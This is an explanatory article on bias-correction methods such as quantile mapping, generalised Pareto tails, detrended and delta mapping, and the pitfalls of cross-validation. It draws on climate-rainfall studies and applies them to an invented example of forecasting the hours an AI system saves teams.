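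Capping can still be the better choice. In *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026) corrected West African rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to match satellite estimates. They fitted the correction to the 2000 to 2018 rainy seasons and used the 2019 and 2020 seasons to choose a rule for the top values. Capping at the largest observed value did better than a constant ratio or a Gumbel curve, whose upper tail is roughly exponential.

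Sagna and colleagues separately corrected several models' output, capping the correction at the 99th percentile. They fitted it to one of the two seasons and applied it to the other, then swapped the seasons. Extending the correction with a constant ratio did worse than capping it on every score.

The test seasons were next to the fitting seasons, so rainfall probably hadn't changed much and few values would have been far out of range. In those conditions a cap adds little error, while a badly estimated extrapolation can add a lot. A cap adds more error when the forecast has moved well beyond the calibration sample, as in the example.

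### Fitting an extreme-value tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides a distribution for the tail alone. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The analyst can keep the lookup table up to *u* and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above it.

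*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a similar procedure for models that predict a quantile from other variables. Quantile regression estimates a moderately high quantile, and a generalised Pareto curve extends the estimate to more extreme ones. Quantile regression alone can be badly biased at extreme levels, where few observations exceed the quantile.

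Among values that exceed *u*, the share that exceeds it by more than *y* is

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale parameter *σ* sets the typical size of the excess. The shape parameter *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) sets how quickly the tail thins out:

- If *ξ* is negative, the tail ends at *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|, and nothing can exceed that value.
- If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), the exponential tail that Meyer and colleagues used.
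- If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy. With *ξ* = 0.5, for instance, doubling a large excess only divides its probability by about four.

Solving for the value at a given rank gives the quantile formula in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026). If *p* is the share of cases at or below the threshold, the quantile at a higher level *τ* is

*Q*(*τ*) = *u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × [((1 − *p*)/(1 − *τ*))^*ξ* − 1]

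Suppose the analyst in the example sets the threshold at the 0.95 quantile of measured savings, 18.6 hours. Fifty of her 1,000 teams exceed it, by an average of 1.67 hours. Many combinations of *σ* and *ξ* give this average excess. The table shows four of them, with the normal curve kept for the predictions.

| Shape parameter *ξ* | 0.99 quantile of next year's savings (hours) | Chance of more than 28 hours |
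|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 25.3 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 29.3 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 33.3 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 39.8 | 8.7% |

A shape parameter *ξ* of −0.3 gives nearly the same result as capping, and −0.1 gives nearly the same result as the normal curves. Fifty cases are too few to distinguish these possibilities, because the standard error of *ξ* would be about 0.13. An estimate of −0.1 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.15, which includes all four rows.

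Lowering the threshold would give the analyst more cases, but the generalised Pareto curve may fit them less well. Holthuijzen and colleagues consider the threshold hard to choose and warn that a poor fit can itself introduce outliers. When they tried a generalised Pareto tail on rainfall in the north-eastern United States, it did no better than their simpler methods.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with the same problem in setting prediction intervals from a limited calibration sample. It warns that a quantile from a fitted generalised Pareto tail can be too low, because the sample is finite and the curve is only an approximation. One remedy is to use the upper end of a confidence interval for a slightly more extreme quantile. For an error rate of 1%, the analyst could take the upper end of a 99.5% confidence interval for the 0.995 quantile. This gives a cautious limit, useful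 for deciding how much protection to build, but it would be too high as a best estimate.

### A break at the edge of the calibration period

An empirical mapping that works well on its calibration sample can behave differently on other data. In *Robust handling of extremes in quantile mapping*, Berg, Bosshard and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of this in 67 regional climate simulations of Scandinavia under a high-emissions scenario. They used MIdAS, a Swedish correction system that fits a smooth version of the lookup table to data from 1971–2000. It continued the curve with a slope of 1 beyond the table's range.

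Berg and colleagues examined the wettest day of each year, averaged over all the simulations and the whole land area. The correction brought the simulated maxima close to the observed ones inside the calibration period but had almost no visible effect outside it, and the corrected series jumped at both ends of the period. They attribute this to the extrapolation rule, which was likely to act on extremes outside the calibration period but not on those inside it.

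Because of the jump, comparing the future with 1971–2000 would exaggerate the increase in the wettest day by almost 3 mm, about twice the increase that the uncorrected simulations showed by mid-century. Data from single locations would not have revealed the problem, because yearly maxima there vary too much.

Berg and colleagues first tried to improve the extrapolation by fitting a straight line to the top 5% of the quantile–quantile plot. They used the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between every pair of points, so a few outliers have little influence. The jump remained because the line still applied mainly outside the calibration period.

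They then left the highest values out of the fit. One version dropped the top 1% and fitted the line to the 94th to 99th percentiles, and another dropped the top 5% and used the 90th to 95th. They used the line to correct the extremes in every period, including 1971–2000, and the correction became much more consistent over time. The average remaining error in the yearly maxima during the calibration period was less than 1 mm a day, which they considered small enough to do without extreme value theory.

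The remedy made the average less accurate. Dropping the top 5% of values left the corrected yearly totals clearly too low, because the heaviest days contribute much of a year's rain. Dropping only the top 1% gave totals closer to the observations and worked about as well for the extremes. Dropping the top values also weakened the upward trend in rainfall, most strongly in the 5% version. Berg and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between the mean and the extremes is unavoidable.

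No one appears to have looked for a similar break in AI forecasts, but one could occur. A lookup table fitted to older AI systems corrects those systems almost perfectly, including the best of them, but a new system that scores higher than all of them has to be corrected by an extrapolation rule. Part of the apparent progress from the old systems to the new one may then come from the change of rule. An analyst with enough systems could test the extrapolation as Berg and colleagues did, by leaving the top few systems out of the fit and checking how well the extrapolation predicts their measured values.

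### A constant shift for the upper quantiles

The top of the lookup table is noisy, so Holthuijzen and colleagues used a hybrid method that applies empirical quantile mapping only up to a threshold and adds one constant to every value above it. The constant is the observed value minus the simulated value at the threshold's rank. If the simulated value there is 12 mm and the observed one is 9.1 mm, the method lowers all higher values by 2.9 mm.

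This method is like adding the last correction, but it measures the difference at a lower rank, where there is plenty of data. In the invented example, the largest of 1,000 measured savings varies by about 1.4 hours from sample to sample, while the 79th percentile varies by less than 0.2 hours.

They tested the method on simulated daily rainfall for 1976–2005 around Lake Champlain, on the US–Canada border, using records from 85 weather stations. They fitted a separate correction for each calendar month, left out each of five blocks of consecutive years in turn, and compared the corrected rainfall with observations from the omitted years. The table gives the average absolute error across quantiles.

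| Correction | Error over all quantiles (mm) | Error in the top 5% (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 7.12 |
| Empirical quantile mapping | 0.70 | 3.45 |
| Hybrid with constant shift | 0.66 | 1.73 |

The hybrid method halved the error in the top 5%, but its advantage across the whole distribution was too small to be statistically significant. Holthuijzen and colleagues had chosen the 79th percentile as the threshold because it minimised the error in the top 5% in the same kind of test, so the comparison probably favours their method somewhat. The two methods were also much closer on yearly statistics of rainfall averaged over all the stations, such as the total from the wettest days.

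In one September test, the lookup table failed on extreme rainfall. In the years used for fitting, simulated extremes were far lower than observed ones, so the top of the table rose steeply and turned a simulated 58.6 mm of rain into 81.8 mm. But in the years left out, the simulated extremes were slightly too high. The hybrid method lowered the same value to 58.1 mm, which was much closer to the value needed to match the observations.

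Rahimi and colleagues later applied the method to nine global climate models and 20 rainfall stations in South Florida, with the upper threshold at the 95th percentile. At their Miami station, it reduced the error in daily rainfall by up to 70%, depending on the month. In future projections under a high-emissions scenario, plain empirical mapping gave high rainfall quantiles up to 26% lower than the hybrid did, a difference in the opposite direction from the September case. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as underestimation by the plain method, but that can't yet be checked against observed rainfall.

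A constant shift works less well when the whole forecast moves upwards. In the invented example, the 79th percentile of the calibration predictions is 11.6 hours, and the shift there is 3.6 hours. About 88% of next year's predictions lie above that threshold, so the correction adds 3.6 hours to almost the entire forecast and keeps the proxy's narrow spread. The 0.99 quantile is 22.3 hours, and the chance of saving more than 28 hours is about 1 in 10 million, compared with 2.3% under the normal curves. The Lake Champlain tests could not reveal this weakness because the fitting and test years came from the same three decades and only about a fifth of the values lay above the threshold.

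## How a correction can change the forecast trend

In the invented example, quantile mapping doubled the predicted rise in average savings from 4 hours to 8. Some climate scientists regard such a change as an error, while others think it can correct a fault in the proxy. With a corrected spread of 4 hours, a team's chance of saving more than 25 hours is 1.2% if the average rises by 4 hours and 10.6% if it rises by 8.

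### Why the rise doubled

Measured savings vary twice as much between teams as predicted savings do, so the mapping doubles every difference between two predictions, including the difference between this year's average and next year's. But the calibration sample covers only one AI system in one period, so it contains no information about change over time.

Whether the doubling is right depends on why the proxy's spread is too narrow. If the proxy picks up only half of any difference in savings, a predicted rise of 4 hours means a real rise of 8, and quantile mapping is right. But the proxy may be right about the AI system and miss the variation that comes from how well each manager organises the work. A new AI system doesn't change the managers, so in that case a predicted rise of 4 hours is a real rise of 4. Both explanations fit the two calibration distributions equally well.

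Lehner and colleagues explain that quantile mapping assumes the bias depends on a prediction's value, while methods that keep the trend assume it depends on the prediction's rank. Quantile mapping therefore adds 6 hours to next year's average prediction, the correction for an exceptional team in the calibration sample. A rank-based method adds 2 hours, the correction for an average team.

Quantile mapping can also shrink a trend. Lehner and colleagues give an example with low, middle and high summer temperatures of 20, 25 and 30 °C in the observations and 20, 30 and 32 °C in the simulation. The simulated future temperatures are 25, 35 and 36 °C, a warming of 5, 5 and 4 degrees. After quantile mapping, the future values are 22.5, 33 and 34 °C, which are 2.5, 8 and 4 degrees above the observations. A rank-based correction gives 25, 30 and 34 °C and keeps the simulated warming at all three ranks.

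### Detrended quantile mapping

Detrended quantile mapping removes the predicted change in the mean, applies quantile mapping, and then puts the change back. With *f* as the mean of the new forecast and *m* as the mean of the calibration predictions, the additive formula is:

corrected value = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x* − (*f* − *m*))) + (*f* − *m*)

If a team's prediction is 16 hours, subtracting 4 hours first gives 12. The mapping turns 12 into 16, and adding the 4 hours back gives 20. Ordinary quantile mapping would have given 24. The corrected forecast has a mean of 16 hours and a standard deviation of 4, as it did after variance scaling, so the chance of saving more than 25 hours is again 1.2%.

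For quantities with a true zero, such as rainfall, the analyst can divide and multiply instead:

corrected value = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x* × *m*/*f*)) × *f*/*m*

This version keeps the predicted 40% rise, which takes the average saving from 12 to 16.8 hours. The standard deviation is still 4 hours, and the chance of saving more than 25 hours is 2.0%.

Both versions preserve only the trend in the mean. If the proxy also predicted that the standard deviation between teams would grow from 2 to 3 hours, additive detrended mapping would double this change too. The corrected standard deviation would be 6 hours, and the chance of saving more than 25 hours would be 6.7%.

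### Quantile delta mapping

Cannon and colleagues developed quantile delta mapping to keep the predicted change at every rank. The analyst makes four calculations for each new prediction:

1. She finds its rank among the new predictions, rather than among the calibration predictions.
2. She looks up the calibration prediction with the same rank and works out how far the new prediction has moved from it.
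3. She looks up the measured value with the same rank.
4. She applies the change from step 2 to that measured value.

If *H* is the distribution function of the new predictions, the additive formula is:

corrected value = *G*⁻¹(*H*(*x*)) + [*x* − *F*⁻¹(*H*(*x*))]

A prediction of 16 hours is higher than 84% of next year's predictions. The calibration prediction at that rank was 12 hours, so the predicted change is 4 hours. The measured saving at that rank was 16 hours, and adding the change gives a corrected prediction of 20 hours.

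In the running example, the proxy predicts a rise of 4 hours at every rank, so additive delta mapping and additive detrended mapping give the same result. They differ if the predicted spread changes. If the predicted standard deviation grew from 2 to 3 hours, delta mapping would add one hour to the measured standard deviation, compared with two under detrended mapping. Delta mapping would then give a corrected standard deviation of 5 hours and a 3.6% chance of saving more than 25 hours.

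The multiplicative formula uses the ratio of the two predictions:

corrected value = *G*⁻¹(*H*(*x*)) × *x*/*F*⁻¹(*H*(*x*))

For the same team, the ratio is 16/12, so the measured 16 hours becomes 21.3. The chance of saving more than 25 hours is about 3.3%, almost three times the chance under the additive form. The difference is larger at higher ranks. At the 0.99 quantile, the prediction rises from 14.7 to 18.7 hours, or by 27%. Applied to 21.3 hours, a 27% increase adds 5.8 hours, compared with 4 under the additive form.

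The multiplicative form preserves the relative change at every rank, including the median, but may not preserve it in the mean. In the example, the mean rises by 39% instead of 40%. Lehner and colleagues tested a similar method for rainfall, with an extra step to restore the change in the mean.

Delta mapping also avoids most of the problems with values outside the calibration range. The largest of 1,000 new predictions has the top rank in its own distribution, so the analyst pairs it with the largest measured saving, 25 hours, and adds 4. She doesn't need an extrapolation rule. But the result still depends on that single measurement, which is as noisy as before.

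Cannon and colleagues show that the additive formula is the same as an earlier method, equidistant matching, whose inventors started by assuming that the proxy's bias at each rank stays constant over time. An analyst who keeps the predicted change at every rank is therefore making that assumption, even if she doesn't state it.

### Tests on invented and simulated rainfall

Cannon and colleagues first compared the methods on invented rainfall data. Observed and simulated rainfall both had a mean of 30, but the standard deviation was 15 in the observations and 10.5 in the simulation. The simulated future mean was 42, a rise of 40%, with no change in standard deviation. Quantile mapping increased the rise to 58.6%. Multiplying the 40% rise by the ratio of the standard deviations (15/10.5) gives 57%, so most of the increase comes from that ratio and the rest from the shape of the distributions.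 Detrended mapping and delta mapping both kept the rise close to 40%.

In this case, the simulated spread was too small, which inflated the trend. A later sentence in the paper describes the opposite effect, but the worked case and the Canadian results below both support the direction given here.

They then corrected daily rainfall over Canada from three global climate models under a high-emissions scenario, using 1971–2000 as the calibration period. To study extremes, they estimated the 20-year return value, the daily rainfall that a year's wettest day has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding. The table shows the largest increase in this value at any location from 1971–2000 to 2071–2100.

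| Rainfall data | Largest increase in the 20-year extreme |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 117% |
| Quantile mapping | 573% |
| Detrended quantile mapping | 241% |
| Quantile delta mapping | 138% |

These are the worst cases. The median increase across locations was 18% to 37% in the uncorrected models and 29% to 53% after quantile mapping. Wherever quantile mapping added more than 300 percentage points to the increase, the climate model had underestimated the variability of the wettest days in the calibration period.

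Even delta mapping inflated the median increase, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 depending on the climate model and the period. It preserves changes in the quantiles of daily rainfall, but that doesn't guarantee that it preserves changes in a statistic of yearly maxima. For total yearly rainfall, which mainly reflects the mean, delta mapping reproduced the simulated changes worst of the three methods in two of the climate models and best in the third.

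Cannon and colleagues give a physical reason to distrust the largest increases, though they do not claim that the uncorrected trends are realistic. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and the models projected a median winter warming of about 10 °C in northern Canada by 2100. That much warming would roughly double the water vapour, which seems far too little to produce a fivefold or sixfold increase in extreme rainfall.

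### Scaled distribution mapping

*Scaled distribution mapping* (Switanek, Troch and colleagues, 2017) proposed another method that keeps the trend. It works much like delta mapping, but it uses fitted curves instead of ranked data and also adjusts how often it rains and how rare each event is.

In one example, the heaviest simulated rainfall of 2071–2100 was 35.8 mm, which is 1.17 times the 30.6 mm at the same rank on the curve for the simulated past. The method then compares recurrence intervals, which were 385 days for the 35.8 mm event, 2,000 days for the heaviest event in the simulated past, and 1,667 days for the heaviest observed event. Scaling 1,667 by 385/2,000 gives 321 days. The analyst reads off the observed rainfall with a 321-day recurrence interval and multiplies it by 1.17.

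Switanek and colleagues compared scaled distribution mapping with quantile mapping across Europe, using one regional climate model. Quantile mapping inflated the projected changes by more than 1 °C in temperature and more than 10% in rainfall over large regions, whereas scaled distribution mapping changed them very little.

Switanek and colleagues also tested whether quantile mapping's corrections are stable enough to justify changing a trend. They corrected the same simulated weather for 2071–2100 twice, calibrating first on 1951–1980 and then on 1976–2005. In some places, the two results differed by nearly as much as the projected change. The researchers conclude that a correction should keep the original trend until somebody can justify changing it. Their test shows that quantile mapping's changes to a trend can be unreliable, but not that the original trend is right.

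### The dispute over inflation

The argument about trends grew out of an older one about regression. In 1959 William Klein and two colleagues noted that regression forecasts of temperature predicted extremes less often than they occurred. Regression predicts the average outcome for a given input, and averages vary less than individual outcomes. One remedy, called inflation, multiplies the predicted departures from the mean by a constant so that their spread matches the observed spread.

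von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, rejected the remedy. Downscaling means estimating local weather from large-scale conditions, and the same large-scale conditions can produce different local weather. Inflation attributes all the local variation to the large-scale input, which is false, and it increases the mean squared error. Instead, von Storch recommended adding random noise to the regression forecast to represent the variation that the input can't explain. He noted that no one had yet compared the two approaches directly.

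Maraun extended the criticism to quantile mapping in a 2013 paper, *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*. He took daily rainfall that a regional climate model had simulated for one 25-km-wide grid square in Germany's Harz Mountains and mapped it separately to the records of 20 rain gauges inside the square. The corrected distribution at each gauge matched the observations exactly. But a single simulated value determined each day's rainfall at all 20 gauges, so heavy rain fell on all of them on the same day. Averaged over the gauges, the extremes were about 30% too high, and too many days were completely dry.

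Quantile mapping also changed trends. At one gauge, it raised the highest winter maxima, which came early in the simulated record, by about 80%, and the lower maxima near the end by only about 30%. This made the downward trend steeper. Maraun considers quantile mapping feasible when the simulation and the observations have a similar resolution. The problem arises when the target varies in ways the proxy doesn't resolve.

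A similar problem could arise in AI forecasting if an analyst mapped one benchmark score to the savings of 20 companies. In her forecast, the companies would all do exceptionally well or badly together, so she could get each company's distribution right and still greatly overstate the chance of an extreme total.

Gerd Bürger replied in a 2014 comment that defended inflation and criticised the use of random noise. According to Maraun's *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"*, Bürger held that inflation does not affect trends, and that Maraun's criticism assumed local trends must follow large-scale ones. Bürger pointed out that a slight change in the wind over mountains might strongly change rainfall in a particular valley.

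Maraun agreed that local trends can differ from large-scale ones. If the difference depends on the large-scale input, regression can capture it with a separate slope for each place. If it doesn't, inflation can't add the missing information. In both cases, inflation multiplies the predicted trend by the inflation factor, which depends on the amount of unexplained variation, not on the cause of the trend.

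He also used 100,000 simulated cases to test how well the methods predicted whether an outcome would exceed the 95th percentile. The table gives Brier skill scores, which are based on the squared error of the forecast probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 1, always giving the long-run frequency scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. The first two methods give only a yes or no, while the third calculates a probability from the whole distribution around the regression forecast.

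| Correlation between input and outcome | Regression value | Inflated value | Regression with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation did worst at every correlation, even though it was meant to improve forecasts of extremes. Probabilities did best, but even they had little skill at a correlation of 0.5.

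Glahn, one of the developers of model output statistics, still thought Maraun had gone too far. In *Comment on "Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling"*, Glahn (2016) agrees that probabilities would be an excellent solution if users accept them. But many users need a single value, and for them he considers inflation one workable way to forecast rare events, though he doesn't claim it is the best.

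With a correlation of 0.5 and normal distributions, the regression value exceeds the observed 95th percentile in only about 1 case in 2,000, although observations exceed it in 1 case in 20. A user who relied only on the regression value would therefore almost never get a warning. The inflated value gives a warning in 1 case in 20, but only about a quarter of those warnings are right. Someone who can tolerate false alarms might reasonably prefer the inflated value. This supports Glahn on single warnings, but it doesn't answer Maraun's objection that inflation multiplies the trend.

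### Regression in the running example

Regression requires paired data because it depends on the correlation *r* between predicted and measured savings:

corrected value = *M* + *r* × (*S*/*s*) × (*x* − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 0.5 × 4/2 = 1, so regression gives a rise of 4 hours. Inflation divides this slope by the correlation, which increases the slope to 2 and the rise to 8 hours. Quantile mapping gives the same line as inflated regression when the distributions are normal.

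The regression values alone have a mean of 16 hours and a standard deviation of 2, so they understate the tail as badly as a mean shift does. The analyst can restore the missing variation by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 hours, the typical size of the regression's errors. This raises the forecast's standard deviation to 4 hours and the chance of saving more than 25 hours to 1.2%. The result matches additive delta mapping only because the slope is 1 here. The table shows other correlations, with the noise adjusted for each.

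| Correlation | Rise in average savings (hours) | Chance of more than 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 8 | 10.6% |

Every row has the same calibration distributions, so an analyst who sees only those distributions can't tell which row applies. Quantile mapping always gives the last row's result, as though the proxy explained all the differences between teams.

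Regression has its own weakness when an analyst uses it to forecast a change over time, because she must assume that the average saving for a given prediction will be the same next year. This assumption may fail if much of the scatter comes from random errors in the predictions, which flatten the regression slope between teams but average out when she compares one year's mean with the next. In the example, if all the scatter came from such errors, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the proxy moves by only a quarter of an hour for each real hour. A predicted rise of 4 hours would then correspond to a real rise of 16. Paired data from a single period can't rule out that the scatter comes from such errors, although knowledge of how the proxy works might.

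### All the corrections compared

The table lists the results for next year's AI system, ordered by the chance of saving more than 25 hours. The rise is the corrected mean for next year minus the corrected mean for the calibration sample. The regression rows use an assumed correlation of 0.5.

| Correction | Rise (hours) | Mean (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | 0.99 quantile (hours) | Chance of more than 25 hours |
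|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 2 | 18.7 | about 2 in 100 million |
| Mean shift | 4 | 16 | 2 | 20.7 | about 3 in a million |
| Regression, without noise | 4 | 16 | 2 | 20.7 | about 3 in a million |
| Quantile mapping with a constant upper shift | 5.7 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 22.3 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Ratio scaling | 4.8 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 22.4 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Variance scaling around the forecast mean | 4 | 16 | 4 | 25.3 | 1.2% |
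| Detrended quantile mapping, additive | 4 | 16 | 4 | 25.3 | 1.2% |
| Quantile delta mapping, additive | 4 | 16 | 4 | 25.3 | 1.2% |
| Regression, with noise | 4 | 16 | 4 | 25.3 | 1.2% |
| Detrended quantile mapping, multiplicative | 4.8 | 16.8 | 4 | 26.1 | 2.0% |
| Quantile delta mapping, multiplicative | 4.7 | 16.7 | 4.7 | 27.1 | 3.3% |
| Variance scaling around the calibration mean | 8 | 20 | 4 | 29.3 | 10.6% |
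| Quantile mapping with normal curves | 8 | 20 | 4 | 29.3 | 10.6% |

The chance is below 0.1% under every method that leaves the spread near 2 hours, and at least 1.2% under every method that corrects it to 4 hours or more. Among the methods that correct the spread, the chance varies by up to a further factor of nine depending on how they treat the trend.

### Keeping or altering the trend

Maraun and colleagues think statistics alone can't settle whether to keep a simulated trend, and they advise keeping it if it is credible. A correction fitted to differences between days can alter a trend sensibly only if the same errors also apply to changes over decades. They say this might not hold, because a 25 °C day may be a rare sunny day in today's climate but an overcast, rainy one in a warmer climate. The simulation could have a different bias on each kind of day.

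The argument for changing the trend is that some errors depend on the value being measured. If a climate model's error grows as temperatures rise, the simulated warming is itself wrong, and a method that preserves the trend preserves this error. Gobiet (2015) found that quantile mapping changed the average warming in a set of European simulations by up to 15% in some regions. His mathematical analysis shows that this change corresponds to the effect of value-dependent errors, so removing that effect could make the trend more accurate. In the running example, if the proxy picks up only half of any difference in savings, quantile mapping recovers the real rise of 8 hours, while delta mapping misses half of it.

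A trend can also be wrong for reasons that neither kind of correction addresses. Maraun and colleagues describe spring warming in California's Sierra Nevada. As snow melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which should make the mountains warm faster than the lowlands. A detailed regional model shows this pattern, but a coarse global model does not because its mountains are too smooth. A correction that keeps the global model's trend also keeps this error. Quantile mapping changes the trend, but not in any systematic way, because it uses day-to-day differences from a model without realistic mountains, and these contain no information about melting snow.

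A correction that preserves the trend at each location can still distort the overall pattern. In another of their examples, a climate model put the Atlantic storm track, and with it Western Europe's heaviest winter rain, about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. The model predicted that the storms would move north, but correcting the mean at each location made the area of heaviest rain appear to move south.

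Analysts can also face a trade-off between preserving the trend and correcting the tail. In *Assessing the impact of bias correction approaches on climate extremes*, Zhang, Chapman and colleagues compared three methods on climate simulations of Queensland, Australia. Linear scaling and empirical quantile mapping did best on average climate. On extremes, empirical quantile mapping and a method based on fitted distributions did best, and linear scaling tended to do worst. But only linear scaling left the simulated climate change unaltered. Delta mapping is meant to avoid this trade-off, but its results are only as reliable as the trend it preserves.

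For AI forecasts, measuring the target under two successive AI systems would give more direct evidence. In the running example, the analyst could compare the measured rise in average savings with the predicted one. If she measured 100 teams each time, the standard error of the measured rise would be about 0.6 hours, small enough to distinguish a rise of 4 hours from one of 8. But this would cover only one change of AI system, and the next might affect the proxy differently.

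## Testing a bias correction

Analysts usually test a correction by fitting it to part of the data and checking it against the rest. This is called a holdout test, or cross-validation if they repeat it with different parts left out. It works well when each prediction can be paired with its own outcome. When the analyst knows only the distributions of the proxy and the target, a correction can pass even if the two are unrelated.

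### Turning ocean temperatures into European rain

Maraun and colleagues showed this with a deliberately absurd correction. They used quantile mapping to turn winter temperatures from a patch of the Southern Ocean, on the exact opposite side of the globe from central Europe, into central European rainfall. They fitted the mapping to data from 1961–1980 and tested it on data from 1981–2000.

In the test period, the "corrected" temperatures gave a reasonable map of both average and heavy rainfall. The quantile–quantile plot looked reasonable even near Venice, where average rainfall had risen by 28% between the two periods while the matching ocean temperature had fallen by 0.29 °C.

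The mapping passed because it gives any input the distribution of the observed rainfall. The match carries over to the test period if the distributions of the input and the rainfall don't change much. The procedure doesn't require a warm day over the ocean to be a wet day in Europe.

The same thing happens in the invented example. Suppose the analyst replaces the proxy's predictions with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation, fits quantile mapping to 500 teams and tests it on 500 others. The corrected mean will typically be within about 0.4 hours of the measured mean. The table compares random numbers with real proxies and ignores this sampling error.

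| Correlation between proxy and measured savings | Corrected mean (hours) | Corrected standard deviation (hours) | Typical error for one team (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random numbers) | 12 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |

The proxies differ only in the last column. After quantile mapping, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 has a typical error of 4 hours, the same as predicting 12 hours for every team would give.

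### Paired and unpaired data

To calculate that last column, the analyst needs paired data, with an outcome for each prediction. She can then measure each prediction's error, check whether high predictions go with high outcomes, and score probability forecasts one by one.

With unpaired data, a forecaster can compare averages, quantiles and changes over time, but can't measure the error of a single prediction. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which describes an AI weather forecasting system, makes this point about quantile–quantile plots, which compare overall distributions but don't show whether the forecast extremes occurred at the right place and time.

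Climate simulations are usually unpaired with observations, but climate scientists feed the observed large-scale weather into some simulations of the past. Those simulations come closer to paired data, so cross-validation makes sense for them.

No one appears to have repeated the Southern Ocean experiment with AI benchmarks, but the same reasoning should apply. If an analyst maps benchmark scores to a separate survey of hours saved, a good fit on held-out survey answers is almost no evidence of whether the benchmark tracks usefulness. To test that, she would need benchmark scores and hours saved for the same AI systems, teams or tasks.

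### How cross-validation can mislead

Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, worked out what a holdout test measures when the data are unpaired. For a mean shift, the error that remains in the test period is

remaining error = (change in the proxy's mean) − (change in the target's mean)

where both changes run from the fitting period to the test period. Suppose the proxy's mean rises from 10 to 11 hours and the measured mean from 12 to 12.4. The correction adds 2 hours to the new prediction, giving 13, which is 0.6 hours too high. This is the proxy's rise of 1 hour minus the real rise of 0.4. The original bias of 2 hours has dropped out, so the test only compares two trends.

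Over a few decades, much of the difference between a simulated and an observed trend comes from natural fluctuations whose timing the simulation can't reproduce, so the result of the test depends largely on chance. Maraun and Widmann illustrated the four possible results with summer rainfall, fitting a ratio correction to 1956–1980 and testing it on 1981–2005.

| Simulated rainfall from | Observed rainfall from | Is the correction sensible? | Trends | Test result |
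|---|---|---|---|---|
| Børgefjell, Norway | Same place | Yes | Similar | Accepted |
| Bodø, Norway | Same place | Yes | Opposite | Wrongly rejected |
| Southern Mozambique | Norwegian–Finnish border | No | Similar | Wrongly accepted |
| Amazon delta | Northern Portugal | No | Opposite | Rejected |

They argue that the Norwegian corrections are sensible because large weather systems, which the model simulates realistically, bring most of Norway's summer rain. This is a judgement, but the argument requires only that such a case be possible.

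Full cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because swapping the fitting and test periods reverses the sign of the remaining error. An error of +0.6 hours becomes −0.6, and the average is zero. Maraun and Widmann show that the average error in the mean is always zero when the blocks of data have equal length. An analyst should therefore report the size of the error in each block, not only the average.

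The test is more informative when the real change is large compared with random fluctuations. In the tropics, where the main fluctuations last only a few years, a few decades of data may be enough. Maraun and Widmann expect more trouble with rainfall than with temperature, and with extremes than with averages.

For AI forecasts, this suggests being wary of random splits. If an analyst randomly divides one AI system's users in half, neither the proxy nor the target will change much between the halves, so the correction will pass. The split tests for overfitting, but it can't test the stationarity assumption.

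### Features left out of the fit

Maraun and Widmann recommend checking features of the data that the analyst did not use to fit the correction. Maraun and colleagues give several examples of corrections that match the overall distribution and fail such a check:

- At Piura in Peru, extreme rain clusters in El Niño years. Quantile mapping gave the simulated rain the right distribution, but the extremes still didn't cluster in the simulation's El Niño years.
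- In California, the valley city of Fresno is colder than the higher town of Three Rivers on about 7% of spring days. The corrected simulation had the right average difference of 2 °C but never reproduced these reversals.
- Climate models often simulate too many days of very light rain. Removing the excess corrected the number of wet days, but at some European stations it produced too many short dry spells or made long ones too long.

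They also treat a large difference in shape between the two original distributions as a warning. Daily temperatures and daily rainfall have very different distributions, so the Southern Ocean correction would have looked suspicious before any test.

In the invented example, the analyst could fit one correction to all teams and then compare corrected with measured savings in each department. Suppose measured savings average 16 hours among programmers and 8 among lawyers. A correction built on random numbers would give both groups about 12 hours, so it would fail the check. The check requires only the department of each prediction and each measurement, not paired data for each team.

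### Forecasts made forward in time

A test forward in time uses only data available at an earlier date. The analyst fits the correction to older AI systems, records her forecast for a new system, and measures the target after that system is released. Recording the forecast in advance prevents her from adjusting the method after seeing the result.

The formula above still applies, so for the average this test compares the predicted change with the real one. But in AI work the random part may be small enough for the comparison to be informative, as in the invented example with 100 teams measured under each system. Teutschbein and Seibert's test on the warmest years similarly aims to make the test conditions differ from the fitting conditions.

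### Model-as-truth tests

Climate researchers cannot yet check a bias correction against measured rainfall from 2090, so they test it on simulations. In a model-as-truth test, or perfect model experiment, they treat one simulation as reality and a degraded or different simulation as the proxy. They fit the correction to the simulated past and check it against the simulated future.

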